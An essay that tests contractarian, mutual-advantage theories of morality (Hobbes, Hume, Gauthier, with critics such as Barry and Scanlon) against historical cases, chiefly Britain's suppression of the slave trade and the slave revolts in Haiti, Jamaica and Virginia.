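# Moral concern for the powerless as evidence against morality as mutual advantage

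## What mutual-advantage morality claims and how the moral circle is used against it

Mutual-advantage morality is the view that moral rules are those each party does better by keeping, provided the others keep them too. On this view, each person gives up theft and violence against the others and gets safety and trade in return. The main family of theories built on this idea is contractarianism, which grounds moral rules in an agreement among self-interested parties. Its proponents range from Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century to David Gauthier in the twentieth.

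If morality is an exchange for mutual advantage, it is hard to see what the strong could owe a being that can neither help nor harm them. Critics regard this as the theory's weak point and note that people with power have at times protected slaves, disabled people and animals. Writers on the subject often describe this as a widening of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts for their own sake. The critics argue that if the circle has come to include beings with nothing to offer, morality cannot be only a bargain.

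Whether the critics are right depends partly on what happened in each case and partly on what the theory claims. Those claims vary more from author to author than the critics' summary suggests.

### Hobbes and Hume on equality of power

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), described life without government as a war of everyone against everyone, and he argued that this war results from people's equality. Some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but never by enough to make them safe, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Everyone can therefore hope to take what others have, and because everyone knows this, it is prudent to strike first.

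The way out is Hobbes's second law of nature, under which a person should be willing to give up the right to do anything whatever to others, as far as peace requires it, "when others are so too". If the others refuse, nobody has a reason to disarm alone, since that would only expose him to attack. Hobbes added that whoever gives up a right does so for a right in return or for some other good he hopes to get, and he called the mutual transfer of rights a contract.

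The argument depends mostly on equality. It covers a frail adult, who can still plot and find allies, but it does not obviously cover a newborn child or a cow, which can do neither.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume took up that gap in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He asked when justice, meaning chiefly the rules of property and promising, is useful. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would divide goods into mine and yours, just as nobody divides air. If everyone cared for others as much as for himself, the rules would also be unnecessary. Extreme want suspends them too: after a shipwreck, people seize whatever will keep them afloat, and nobody blames them. So does extreme wickedness, since a decent man who falls among ruffians can only defend himself. Justice is useful between these extremes, where goods are scarce but labour can increase them,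 and where people favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantage of fair dealing. The American philosopher John Rawls later named these conditions the circumstances of justice.

Hume then added a condition about power. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could not resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. Humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, he wrote, but justice would not restrain us, and they could have no property rights against us. Society, he thought, "supposes a degree of equality", and without it there is only command and obedience. Later writers call this assumption rough equality, meaning that the parties are close enough in strength that none can safely dominate the rest.

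Hume thought the strong owe the weak gentle treatment as a matter of humanity rather than justice. His own examples suggest that humanity may be weak protection. Animals, he wrote, are plainly in the position of his imaginary creatures. His second example is the superiority of Europeans over American Indians, which had "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with regard to them. He seems to have thought the comparison mistaken, but the Europeans had thrown off the restraints of humanity along with those of justice. His third example is women. Men acting together have the physical force to keep women without property, and in many nations they had done so, but Hume thought that women commonly broke up the male alliance through social skill and charm. The remark is dated, but it usefully shows that bargaining power, meaning what a party can offer or threaten and so what others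 stand to lose by ignoring it, need not be physical strength.

A few paragraphs later, Hume explained how the circle widens. Rules of justice begin within the family because a family cannot subsist without them. They spread to a society of several families, but go no further while they would be useless beyond it. When separate societies begin to deal with one another "for mutual convenience and advantage", the rules extend to those dealings. Each step in this account benefits the people involved, so anyone who cites the growth of the moral circle as evidence against mutual advantage has to show that Hume's explanation fails in the case they cite.

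Hume was a forerunner of the theory, but Gauthier is a purer example of it, because Hume based justice on its usefulness to the public rather than on a gain to each individual.

### Gauthier's agreement

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, argued that moral principles are principles of rational choice. His earlier paper, *Morality and Advantage* (1967), opens with Hume's remark that a theory of morals serves no useful purpose unless it can show that the duties it recommends are also in each person's true interest. Moore, in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, describes *Morals by Agreement* as trying to derive morality from rational, self-interested agents who begin with no moral commitments. Gauthier calls their preferences "non-tuistic", meaning that the agents take no interest in one another's interests. The restriction deliberately makes the task harder, because if even these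 people have reason to be moral, then everyone does.

The argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does best by cheating while the other keeps the bargain. Both therefore cheat, and both end up worse off than if they had kept it. Gauthier tries to explain why anyone should comply by arguing that a rational person will acquire a disposition to keep agreements with others who share that disposition, because they can trust one another and so gain benefits from cooperation that cheats never get.

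What they comply with comes from an imagined bargain. Each party compares what it would get from a proposed set of rules with the most it could have hoped for and with what it would have if there were no agreement. Its relative concession is the share of its possible gain that it gives up:

relative concession = (best possible payoff − payoff under the proposal) ÷ (best possible payoff − payoff with no agreement)

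The rational agreement is the one that makes the largest such concession as small as possible, a principle Gauthier called minimax relative concession. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, he gave up the bargaining picture in 2013. He instead described the parties as cooperators who do not want to leave any joint benefit unclaimed, and who choose the outcome in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible. The parties are just as self-interested as before. When the two principles start from the same baseline, they pick out the same division, because a party's proportionate gain is one minus its relative concession.

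The bargain must also start from a fair position. Gauthier borrowed a condition from John Locke, the Lockean proviso, under which nobody may bring to the bargain what he gained by making others worse off. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, stresses that Gauthier equates morality with impartiality and wanted impartial constraints on the pursuit of self-interest. But this impartiality applies only among the people who take part in the bargain. Gauthier acknowledged in *Morals by Agreement* that animals and people with congenital disabilities fall outside a morality tied to mutuality.

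Gauthier's agreement leaves out animals and severely disabled people because the other parties gain nothing by including them. Their inability to sign or understand a contract cannot be the reason, as Eggers points out in *A challenge to contractarianism*, because the agreement is purely hypothetical and nobody signs it.

### The bargain in numbers

Suppose a strong party can force a weak one to work. Forced labour yields 10 units of goods, but 3 of those are lost to resistance (guards, sabotage, escapes), so coercion leaves the strong party with 7 and the weak party with nothing. The strong party will accept no deal worth less than 7. If the weak party would produce 14 by working freely, the two can reach an agreement in which the strong party gets at least 7 and the weak party gets up to 7.

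More generally, the most that the weak party can get is

(free output − forced output) + cost of resistance

which here is 4 + 3. The 4 is what freedom adds to production, and the 3 is nuisance value. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan has a term that covers both sources: strategic capacities, the abilities to contribute to cooperation or to disrupt it. Changing the numbers shows how much depends on them.

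| Situation | Free output | Forced output | Cost of resistance | Most the weak party can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 14 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Stronger resistance | 14 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| No resistance, and freedom adds nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Forced labour is the more productive | 6 | 10 | 3 | No deal |
| No output and no resistance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the weak party produces 10 units and still gets nothing, because the strong party can take all 10, so being useful doesn't guarantee a share. In the fourth row, free labour yields only 6 while coercion brings the strong party 7, so the strong party would lose by agreeing to any contract that freed the weak party. The last row matters most for the argument about the moral circle. A party that can neither produce nor resist gets nothing, because the calculation doesn't include its suffering, needs or wishes.

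The proviso helps only some of these people. If coercion is the starting point, each side in the original case can gain at most 7. Minimax relative concession gives each side half of that gain, which leaves the weak party with 3.5 and the strong party with 10.5. The proviso rules out that starting point. Suppose the weak party needs the strong party's land to produce anything, and the land is worthless without workers. Then both start from zero and take 7 each, which doubles the weak party's share. The proviso does nothing for a party with no output, because there is no product to divide.

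Gauthier argues that the strong should respect the proviso because people will not reliably keep an agreement extorted from them. That gives the strong a motive for fairness only towards people whose willing compliance they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that unequal natural talents could also bring domination back, even if every trace of past domination had gone.

### Impartiality, fair reciprocity and reasonable rejection

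The British political theorist Brian Barry named "justice as mutual advantage" and contrasted it with "justice as impartiality". His main complaint, as Lister (2010) summarises it in *Justice and Reciprocity*, is that the mutual-advantage theory approves rules that look deeply unjust when power is very unequal. The theory requires only that everyone benefit compared with the alternative to cooperation, and under such inequality domination is a workable alternative. In the example above, a deal that left the weak party with half a unit out of 14 would be better for both sides than forced labour.

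One impartial theory is contractualism, whose best-known form is that of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On his account, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. Contractualism is easily confused with contractarianism, since the names are similar and both theories use the idea of agreement, but in contractualism a person's power has no bearing on whether her objection is reasonable. The worker offered half a unit can reasonably reject the principle behind the offer even if she has no means of resisting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that the two theories also differ over motive. A contractarian wants to justify himself to others because that gets them to do what serves his interests, while a contractualist wants to do so for its own sake.

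Rawls is harder to place. He asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing who they were or what advantages they had. That removes bargaining power from the choice, and he dismissed "to each according to his threat advantage" as a principle of justice. Yet he also thought that people's willingness to do their part depends on others doing theirs. Lister reports that the philosopher Allan Gibbard read this as a middle position between egoism and strict impartiality. In this position, fair reciprocity, people treat well those who treat them well, on principle rather than as a strategy, and they measure the benefits from a fair baseline rather than from what each could seize. Barry replied that it still returns like for like, and so still leaves out those who have nothing to return, an objection that Martha Nussbaum later pressed on behalf of disabled people.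 Lister himself thinks a duty of fair sharing should lapse towards those who are unwilling to reciprocate, but not towards those who are unable to, because a person who cannot contribute shows nobody any disrespect. That seems the better reading of what reciprocity is for. It also takes the theory far from Gauthier's, which excludes people from the bargain because they are unable to contribute.

The most useful distinction for judging the historical argument comes from Buchanan's 1990 article "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice". He separated theories that base a being's claims on its strategic capacities from theories that base them on what the being itself is like, for instance on its needs. Subject-centred morality, to extend his term from justice to morality as a whole, is the view that moral standing rests on what a being is like and not on what it can do for or to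 others. Contractualism is subject-centred because it bases standing on the capacity for reasoning, and so is utilitarianism, which bases it on the capacity for well-being and suffering. If the critics' argument succeeds, it supports subject-centred theories in general. It would not show which of them is right, and contractualism has its own difficulties with animals because it ties standing to rational agency.

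### The argument in premises

The critics' argument can take this form:

Premise 1: If the only moral rules are those that each party gains by keeping, the powerful have no moral duties to beings who can neither benefit nor harm them.

Premise 2: Powerful people have protected such beings.

Premise 3: Gain to the protectors does not account for the protection.

Conclusion: Morality is more than mutual advantage.

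Hume can reject the first premise because he treated gentleness toward the weak as a duty of humanity rather than justice, which makes justice only one part of morality. Gauthier accepted the exclusion of the weak, so he cannot reject the premise as easily. The larger problem is that the argument has two readings, and the evidence does not bear on them equally.

On one reading, mutual advantage explains why people act morally. The theory then implies that people will protect the powerless only if they benefit from it in some way, so a clear case of people protecting the powerless without benefiting is a counterexample. One such case is enough to refute the claim that people are moral only for advantage. The weaker claim that advantage explains most moral behaviour, and nearly all of the moral rules that last, could still be true despite several.

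On the other reading, mutual advantage justifies moral rules, whatever motivates people to follow them. The premises then do not yield the conclusion. A mutual-advantage theorist can grant that a campaigner gave up her fortune for people who could never repay her, and reply that her generosity was admirable but nobody could have demanded it. To block this reply, the critic needs the further premise that the protectors owed the powerless what they gave and would have wronged them by withholding it. Most readers will believe that about slavery, but they believe it on moral grounds, and the historical record of who protected whom does not establish it.

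Hume combined the explanatory and justificatory readings, since he held that justice owes both its origin and its merit to its usefulness. Modern contractarians mostly separate them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they use the contract chiefly to justify morality, though Hobbes may have meant it partly as an explanation. So the history bears most directly on the explanatory claim, whereas Gauthier mainly defended the justificatory one.

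### Three tests for a historical case

Even against the explanatory claim, a case counts as evidence only if those protected lacked power, the protectors lost more than they gained, and the protectors acted for the sake of those they protected.

If the protected group had power, bargaining would have produced much the same result, so the case is not evidence for one theory over the other. A group lacks power when both terms in the sum above are close to zero. The critic has to count what its members could do together as well as alone, since Hobbes's weak men were dangerous mainly in combination. The critic also has to assess the group's power before it was protected. A freed slave with a vote has bargaining power, but he has it because of the protection, so it cannot explain why anyone first protected him.

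Whether protecting the powerless left the protectors worse off depends partly on which gains are counted. Trade, prestige, votes and domestic peace all count, and it matters who receives them, because a minister can win an election with a policy that taxpayers pay for. What the protectors expected matters more than what happened, because a government that foresaw a profit but made a loss was still acting for advantage. The satisfaction of a clear conscience must not count as a gain. If it did, every act of kindness would be self-interested and no conceivable history could be evidence against the theory. Gauthier's restriction to non-tuistic preferences excludes it, because someone who takes no interest in others gets no satisfaction from helping them.

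Motive is the hardest of the three to establish, and it cannot be inferred from the other two. A state might ruin itself freeing a rival's slaves purely to hurt the rival. The slaves would be powerless and the state's sacrifice would be real, but nobody would have acted for the slaves' sake. Public speeches are weak evidence of motive, since people often talk about the suffering of others to get something for themselves. Private letters and the scope of the rule itself are better evidence. A ban on beating horses that applied only in busy streets would suggest concern for passers-by, while one that also covered closed stables would be much harder to explain without some concern for the horse.

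## Britain's suppression of the slave trade

In 1807 the British Parliament banned British subjects from trading in slaves, stopped slave imports into the West Indian colonies and closed British ports to foreign slave traders. The Act did not free anyone who was already enslaved. British governments then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trades. This campaign is a promising case for critics of mutual-advantage morality, because the people it sought to protect were mostly foreigners to whom Britain owed nothing under any bargain.

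The trade that Parliament banned was large. Royal Museums Greenwich counts around 1,340 slaving voyages from British ports between 1791 and 1800, carrying nearly 400,000 people. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, put Britain's share of the Atlantic trade at 52 per cent between 1791 and 1805, and the share was rising.

### How the suppression worked

The navy could not lawfully stop a foreign merchant ship in peacetime, so a slaver could escape a British patrol by flying another country's flag. Britain therefore needed every maritime state to sign a treaty letting each side's warships search the other's merchant ships. It also wanted joint courts to try the captured crews, and the power to condemn a ship fitted out for slaving even with no slaves on board. By 1826, France, Spain, Portugal, Brazil and the United States had all agreed in principle to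 end the trade, but none would accept terms that worked. Enforcement of Britain's own ban was weak too. *Those who wish to see the Slave System decline* (2025), a history of abolitionism at Cambridge, describes the university petitioning Parliament again in 1814, after the first years of the Act had shown it to be "a paper tiger".

From the late 1830s the government relied more on force. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1845 it did the same for Brazilian ships. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there, and Brazil yielded that year and acted to end the trade. Cuba, the last large market, banned slave imports in 1867.

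The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan used archival records to measure the patrols, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution summarises their results in *The British War on Slavery* (2025). At the peak, around 1850, over 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery duty. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the traffic averaged 525,000 people a decade between 1811 and 1850, so the navy freed well under a tenth of those shipped. The patrols were at best a modest success, and Brazil's own law of 1850 did far more to reduce the traffic. Kaufmann and Pape give Britain more credit because they attribute the Brazilian and Cuban bans to British coercion.

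### What it cost

Kaufmann and Pape chose the case because they thought it was the most expensive moral effort any state had made abroad in modern times. They count an action as costly and moral only if its supporters justify it on moral grounds, it leaves the country's citizens worse off on balance, and many of those citizens know it has costs. The strongest supporters must also bear part of the loss, which rules out cases where a small group acts on its principles entirely at others' expense.

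Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the suppression campaign, mostly from disease. Sullivan, in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, gives more than 1,500 naval deaths, and a webinar from History Reclaimed, a campaigning history site, gives more than 2,000 casualties. Kaufmann and Pape's estimate is higher partly because it also includes soldiers and civilian officials in West Africa.

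Their estimate of the economic cost has eight parts.

| Source of loss | Average yearly cost, 1808–67 (% of national income) |
|---|---|
| The slave trade itself, with the goods sold to slavers | 0.55 |
| Lost sales to the West Indian colonies | 0.54 |
| Dearer sugar for British households | 0.24 |
| Lost business in shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Lost sales to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
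| Customs duties no longer collected | 0.08 |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |
| Total as printed | 1.78 |

The often-repeated figure of 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years comes from the total. The rows add up to 1.95, which exceeds the total by 0.17, exactly the amount in the row for exports to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape may have left that row out because the slave-trade row already includes goods sold to slave traders, but they don't explain the difference.

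The larger problem is what the figure measures. Government spending, including the compensation that Parliament paid when it ended colonial slavery in the 1830s, comes to 0.14 per cent. Most of the rest is business that Britons might otherwise have done. But losing an export order doesn't cost a country the order's full value, because the workers and ships can usually do something else, and Kaufmann and Pape do not show how far they allowed for this. Some of the lost West Indian trade also followed from emancipation, a separate decision from pursuing foreign slavers.

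Kaufmann and Pape report that between 1975 and 1996 rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of their national product in untied development aid (aid that the recipient need not spend on the donor's goods). The British government spent a smaller share than that on suppressing the slave trade. The British effort was far more expensive than this aid only if the estimates of lost trade are about right, so the claim that it was the most expensive effort in modern times depends on those estimates.

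Other comparisons also suggest a smaller sum. According to History Reclaimed's *Britain, Slavery and Anti-Slavery* (2021), the historian David Eltis found that the British spent almost as much on suppressing the slave trade between 1816 and 1862 as they had made in profit from it over the same number of years before 1807. The Institute of Economic Affairs (2024), a free-market think tank, argues that the trade mattered no more to the British economy than brewing or sheep farming. If so, it did less for British industry than many people suppose, and giving it up was a smaller sacrifice. All of these figures still show a loss for Britain.

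### Whether slavery had stopped paying

The Trinidadian historian Eric Williams made the best-known argument that Britain gave up nothing of value. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that slavery had helped Britain to industrialise but no longer suited a country moving towards free trade. He thought the sugar colonies were already in decline and depended on protected markets. If he was right, a mutual-advantage theorist can easily explain abolition.

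In *Econocide* (1977), the American historian Seymour Drescher argued from trade and production figures that the slave system was thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Kaufmann and Pape rely partly on his data. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07, and the world's slave colonies produced a record amount of sugar in 1805, over half of it in British territory. In the thirty-five years after the ban, British West Indian output fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. That comparison is weaker evidence because the period includes emancipation, but the figures from before 1807 suggest that the industry was not dying.

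Historians still disagree about how far Drescher's correction goes. In *Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries* (Walvin and Radburn 2026), four historians briefly explain why Britain abolished slavery. Walvin says that the economic explanation has become the general consensus this century, though he thinks it neglects a wider change in British attitudes to cruelty. In 1999, Kaufmann and Pape had called Williams's claim of decline discredited. Katie Donington, another of the four, points out that older colonies such as Jamaica had exhausted soil, while British Guiana stayed highly profitable until abolition. Drescher seems to have the stronger argument on whether the trade was still profitable in 1807.

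Yet a government might give up a profitable trade to gain something else. Radburn argues that abolition gave Britain a pretext to police the sea lanes and put pressure on rival states, and cover for colonising Africa, where British forces attacked and annexed the territory of rulers who refused to sign anti-slavery treaties. These gains were real, but most came late. Kaufmann and Pape observe that the West African naval stations were thousands of miles from the valuable sea routes, and that the first with much commercial promise was Lagos, in 1861. The stations became more useful during the scramble for African colonies in the 1880s, which nobody in 1807 could have planned for. Meanwhile, searching French ships damaged relations with France in the 1840s, and there was a war scare with the United States.

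By the late 1830s, almost everyone in Britain except West Indian planters stood to lose from suppressing the slave trade, because fewer slaves in Brazil and Cuba meant more expensive sugar. The planters lobbied for suppression, but by then they had no political influence. This is evidence against the more specific suspicion that Britain, having given up its own supply of slaves, wanted to deprive its competitors of theirs.

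### National standing and religious reform

Britons had known for generations that the slave trade was brutal, so if money does not explain the campaign against it, the campaign's start in the 1780s needs another explanation. The American historian Christopher Leslie Brown attributes the timing to the loss of the American colonies. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his work, he says that during the quarrel with the colonies, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters. Few people acted on these accusations at first, but they made slavery a political subject. After Britain's defeat, opposing slavery offered a way to recover a sense of national virtue, which Brown calls "moral capital". The publisher's summary of his book *Moral Capital* says that abolitionism was as much for the abolitionists themselves as for enslaved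 Africans.

Brown thinks that nearly all of the abolitionists had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much as ending slavery. He doesn't mean that they were frauds, and he thinks people normally come to a cause this way. Thomas Clarkson, whom he considers the movement's most important figure in England, was in his early twenties and wanted to make a name for himself. The only exception Brown allows is the Quaker writer Anthony Benezet.

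Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on religion. The core of the movement came from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, whom the law barred from universities and various public offices. They saw colonial slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established Church, both of which were allied with planters. They also believed God punishes nations. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen asked why a country as just as England faced war and possible revolution, and told readers to look to Africa and the West Indies "for the sources of [God's] wrath".

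The Dissenters were a small minority and could not change the law alone. In the years before 1807 about thirty members of the House of Commons firmly supported abolition, and the planters and merchants could count on roughly as many. The rest had to be won over. Conservative politicians had suppressed most reform groups during the war with revolutionary France and wanted to look responsive to public opinion. Banning the slave trade let them do so without widening the vote or threatening their own position at home. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll each side votes for the other's favourite measure, but here the politicians took up the moral minority's cause and got only respectability in return. After the electoral reform of 1832 Dissenters made up an estimated 21 per cent of voters. The main parties were only 4 to 16 per cent of the vote apart from 1835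 to 1857, and governments found it safer to keep the patrols going than to offend Dissenters.

Gwee and Tan examined parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and, as Marginal Revolution reports, found that ideology was the main factor behind support for the patrols. This result is in some tension with Kaufmann and Pape's emphasis on electoral pressure. But even if politicians supported the patrols only because their voters did, we would still need to explain why the voters cared, since their material interests mostly gave them reason to oppose the patrols.

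### Petitions and sugar

Petitions show how many people cared. Abolitionist committees sent Parliament 102 of them in 1788, with probably more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791–92 they sent 519, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to just under a fifth of the adult male population. In 1814, when it seemed the peace settlement might leave the foreign trades alone, petitions gathered 750,000 signatures.

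Signing a petition requires little sacrifice, however, and most signatories had no investment in slavery to lose. A 1789 petition from 769 Sheffield cutlers is better evidence. They said they expected to lose exports to Africa, but asked Parliament to end the slave trade anyway because it was inhumane.

Boycotting slave-grown sugar required more than signing a petition. A household that joined gave up something it wanted week after week, and could not hope to change the price of sugar by itself. Households could also quietly start buying sugar again, so those that kept up the boycott were probably sincere. But abstainers left no list of names, so they are much harder to count than petitioners. Their sacrifice was also modest, and doesn't show that they would have accepted serious hardship.

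The sugar duties are better evidence of how much the public would put up with. According to Kaufmann and Pape, duties that favoured sugar from the British colonies over foreign, largely slave-grown sugar cost British consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. Four years of this cost at least as much as the £20 million that Parliament paid the slave owners. When the government tried to lower the duties in 1841, most abolitionists chose expensive sugar over free trade and helped to bring the government down. The duties also protected British planters, so not everyone who defended them did so out of concern for Africans. After Parliament equalised the duties in 1846, sugar production and the demand for slaves rose sharply in Brazil and Cuba.

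### Whether abolition could have failed to happen

The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill used Brown's research in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition was contingent, meaning that slavery could have remained in place. He wanted to show that moral progress does not follow automatically from economic growth. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, said that reviewers seemed to dispute this part of the book more than almost any other. Many readers find it hard to believe that slavery could have survived into the present, and look for economic or cultural reasons why it would have ended anyway.

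Brown replies to the economic version that slavery was still valuable in the nineteenth century. He knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided to give up slavery, and he thinks it could have lasted well into the twentieth century despite mechanisation. But he has described the odds inconsistently. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes were "actually very unlikely", whereas in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he denies that abolition was inevitable but declines to call it unlikely or highly contingent. He also accepts that nobody can prove what would have happened without the movement.

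The cultural version is harder to dismiss. Walvin places abolition within a broader turn against cruelty in Britain, which also affected the penal code, the treatment of apprentices and blood sports. If that change was already under way, some campaign against slavery was likely even without Clarkson or the American war. Brown himself thinks a movement might still have arisen if Clarkson had died as a child, though it would have looked different, and that Massachusetts might have outlawed slaveholding without a revolution.

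Once the movement existed, the timing of its success depended a good deal on luck. Abolition bills failed narrowly in the Commons six times between 1795 and 1805. But Kaufmann and Pape note that in 1792 all sides had expected abolition to pass before long, and the campaigners kept trying. Given the movement, a British ban at some point in the early nineteenth century therefore looks fairly likely. A lasting worldwide ban is much less certain. France abolished slavery in the 1790s and restored it in 1802, and Brown doubts that Portugal, France or the Netherlands would have ended their slave trades without British pressure.

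One clear case of people protecting others at their own expense refutes the claim that people are moral only for advantage, even if the protectors were lucky to succeed. The critics' argument therefore does not depend on abolition having been inevitable. Whether it was inevitable matters more for predicting what the powerful will usually do.

### Power, cost and motive

The case is strongest in showing that the people it protected lacked power. Africans whom traders might capture in the future could not vote in Britain, petition Parliament or threaten a minister. The Africans who had something to offer were the rulers and merchants who sold captives, and they had an interest in keeping the trade open. The captives' labour was valuable, but the buyers could take it by force. The debates over sugar also showed that free labour in the British West Indies was less efficient than slave labour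 elsewhere. In terms of the earlier worked example, forced labour was more productive, so the strong had nothing to gain from a deal. Slave revolts gave people already in the colonies some bargaining power, but the 1807 Act did not free them.

The decades after 1807 are stronger evidence than the Act itself that Britons accepted the cost of suppressing the slave trade. Abolitionist leaders usually played down the cost of each new step, and many Britons expected other countries to follow Britain's example, so some supporters of the Act may have thought it would cost little. By the 1840s nobody could believe that, because other countries had taken over the business that Britain gave up and the patrols were growing. Ministers gained votes and respectability from the policy, which may explain their conduct, but much of that support came from people who were paying for the policy through taxes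 and higher sugar prices. The Dissenters' bargain with the politicians explains how the policy passed, but not why the Dissenters used their bargaining power for Africans when they had grievances of their own.

Fear of divine punishment complicates the question of motive, because someone who frees a captive to escape God's anger expects to benefit, even if the benefit is imaginary. But most Dissenters thought God was angry because slavery wronged the enslaved, who were also his children, so their fear already involved concern for the enslaved. The Methodist leader John Wesley wrote in 1774 that slaveholding was inconsistent with natural justice, and that if the West Indian islands could not be worked without it, they should stay uncultivated for ever.

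The scope of the policy also suggests moral concern. British abolitionists demanded action against trades in which Britain had no official part. If they had only wanted to end their own country's guilt, they could have stopped when Britain banned its own trade in 1807, much as the United States banned imports in 1808 and did little about slavers' use of its flag. National pride later helped to sustain the policy, and arguments about prestige helped to defeat a motion to withdraw the African squadron in 1850, but pride does not explain well why people signed petitions in 1788 or gave up sugar.

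Abolitionists could be concerned for enslaved people without regarding them as equals. According to Brown, they did not really ask enslaved people what they wanted, and nearly all abolitionists expected freed people to go on working. Many also thought Africans inferior. People can act for the sake of those they neither consult nor regard as equals, as parents do for small children, but the abolitionists were not treating Africans as parties to an agreement.

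## Slave revolts, emancipation and the vote

Africans whom traders had not yet captured had no way to harm Britain for ignoring them, but people already enslaved on the plantations could sometimes make slavery dangerous for their owners. They greatly outnumbered the whites in the sugar colonies, and cane fields burn easily. If fear of them helped bring about their freedom, emancipation was partly a concession to force, and critics of mutual-advantage morality cannot treat it simply as the strong protecting the helpless. The philosopher Philip Kitcher claims in general terms that the oppressed can retaliate, but how much enslaved people gained by retaliating varied greatly from place to place.

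### The Haitian Revolution

In 1791 the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had close to half a million slaves and about 30,000 whites, and was the richest sugar colony in the world. That August, slaves on its northern plain revolted and within weeks burned hundreds of plantations. France could not put down the revolt, but it did not offer the rebels freedom. Its first concession, in April 1792, gave equal political rights to free men of colour, many of whom owned slaves. The government hoped they would help defeat the rebels.

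By early 1793 France was at war with Britain and Spain, which both wanted the colony. Spain held the eastern part of the island and recruited several rebel commanders, including Toussaint Louverture. In June the French commissioner Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, who also faced a revolt by white colonists, promised freedom to slaves who would fight for the Republic. In August he abolished slavery throughout the northern province. The National Convention in Paris extended abolition to all French colonies in February 1794, and Louverture joined the French within months. His army helped drive out the British, who lost more than 10,000 soldiers there, mostly to disease.

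Some of the French acted from principle. Sonthonax had opposed slavery before he needed soldiers, and deputies in the Convention appealed to the rights of man. But France had declared those rights in 1789 and kept slavery legal for more than four years afterward, so military need seems to explain the timing of abolition better than principle does.

In terms of the earlier worked example, the revolt increased the cost of resistance, and the war increased how much freedom added to the rebels' output. The rebels were worth far more to France as free soldiers than as enslaved ones, because an overseer can force a man to cut cane, but it is much harder to force him to fight loyally once he has a musket and the enemy is offering him freedom.

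Napoleon later tried to undo the bargain. In December 1801 he sent an army to Saint-Domingue, and a law of May 1802 kept slavery in colonies such as Martinique, where British occupation had prevented abolition. French troops restored slavery in Guadeloupe after crushing armed resistance. When news of this reached Saint-Domingue, Black officers who had submitted to the French went back to war. Yellow fever killed much of the French army, the survivors surrendered in November 1803, and Jean-Jacques Dessalines declared Haiti independent on 1 January 1804. Slavery lasted in Guadeloupe until 1848. The decree of 1794 had freed people in both colonies, but they kept their freedom only where they could defend it, much as a mutual-advantage theorist would expect.

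### Jamaica and Virginia

Jamaica's Baptist War began on 27 December 1831. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, had planned a strike in which slaves would refuse to return to work unless they were paid. It grew into a revolt of perhaps 60,000 people, about a fifth of the island's slaves. They burned estates across western Jamaica but killed only fourteen whites. Troops and militia defeated them within weeks, killing around 200, and the courts had more than 300 others executed.

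The rebels lost, but Parliament voted to abolish colonial slavery in 1833. News of the rising reached London in February 1832. White colonists in Jamaica blamed the missionaries and wrecked their chapels, which turned many British churchgoers against the planters. William Knibb, a missionary whom the Jamaican authorities had arrested, came to Britain and testified before committees of both Houses. Members of Parliament now had to consider whether delaying emancipation was more dangerous than granting it. Sharpe's followers had shown that slaves could organise across dozens of estates, and the British government would have to pay for troops to stop them doing so again.

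However, the campaign in Britain began before the rising. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted petitions to the House of Commons between 1828 and 1831. The average English constituency sent about 2.5 petitions against slavery and 1.7 for parliamentary reform, the biggest political issue of the time. The main anti-slavery society had 230 local groups. The rising therefore cannot explain why so many people in Britain opposed slavery, though it probably hastened the Act.

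A few months earlier, in August 1831, the enslaved preacher Nat Turner had led a revolt in Virginia that killed about 55 whites. Virginia's legislature debated gradual emancipation that winter but rejected it, and instead passed tighter restrictions on Black preaching and assembly. Both revolts frightened the authorities. But many of Virginia's legislators and their voters owned slaves, while in Britain most voters owned none and many already wanted abolition. Slaves' power to cause trouble helped them much more when the people deciding whether to free them had little to lose by it.

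### Who received the compensation

The 1833 Act gave slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, and gave nothing to the roughly 800,000 enslaved people it covered. It freed children under six at once and made the rest "apprentices", who had to keep working for their former owners for up to six years, without pay for most of the week. After protests in Britain and the colonies, the colonial legislatures ended the scheme early, in 1838, under pressure from London.

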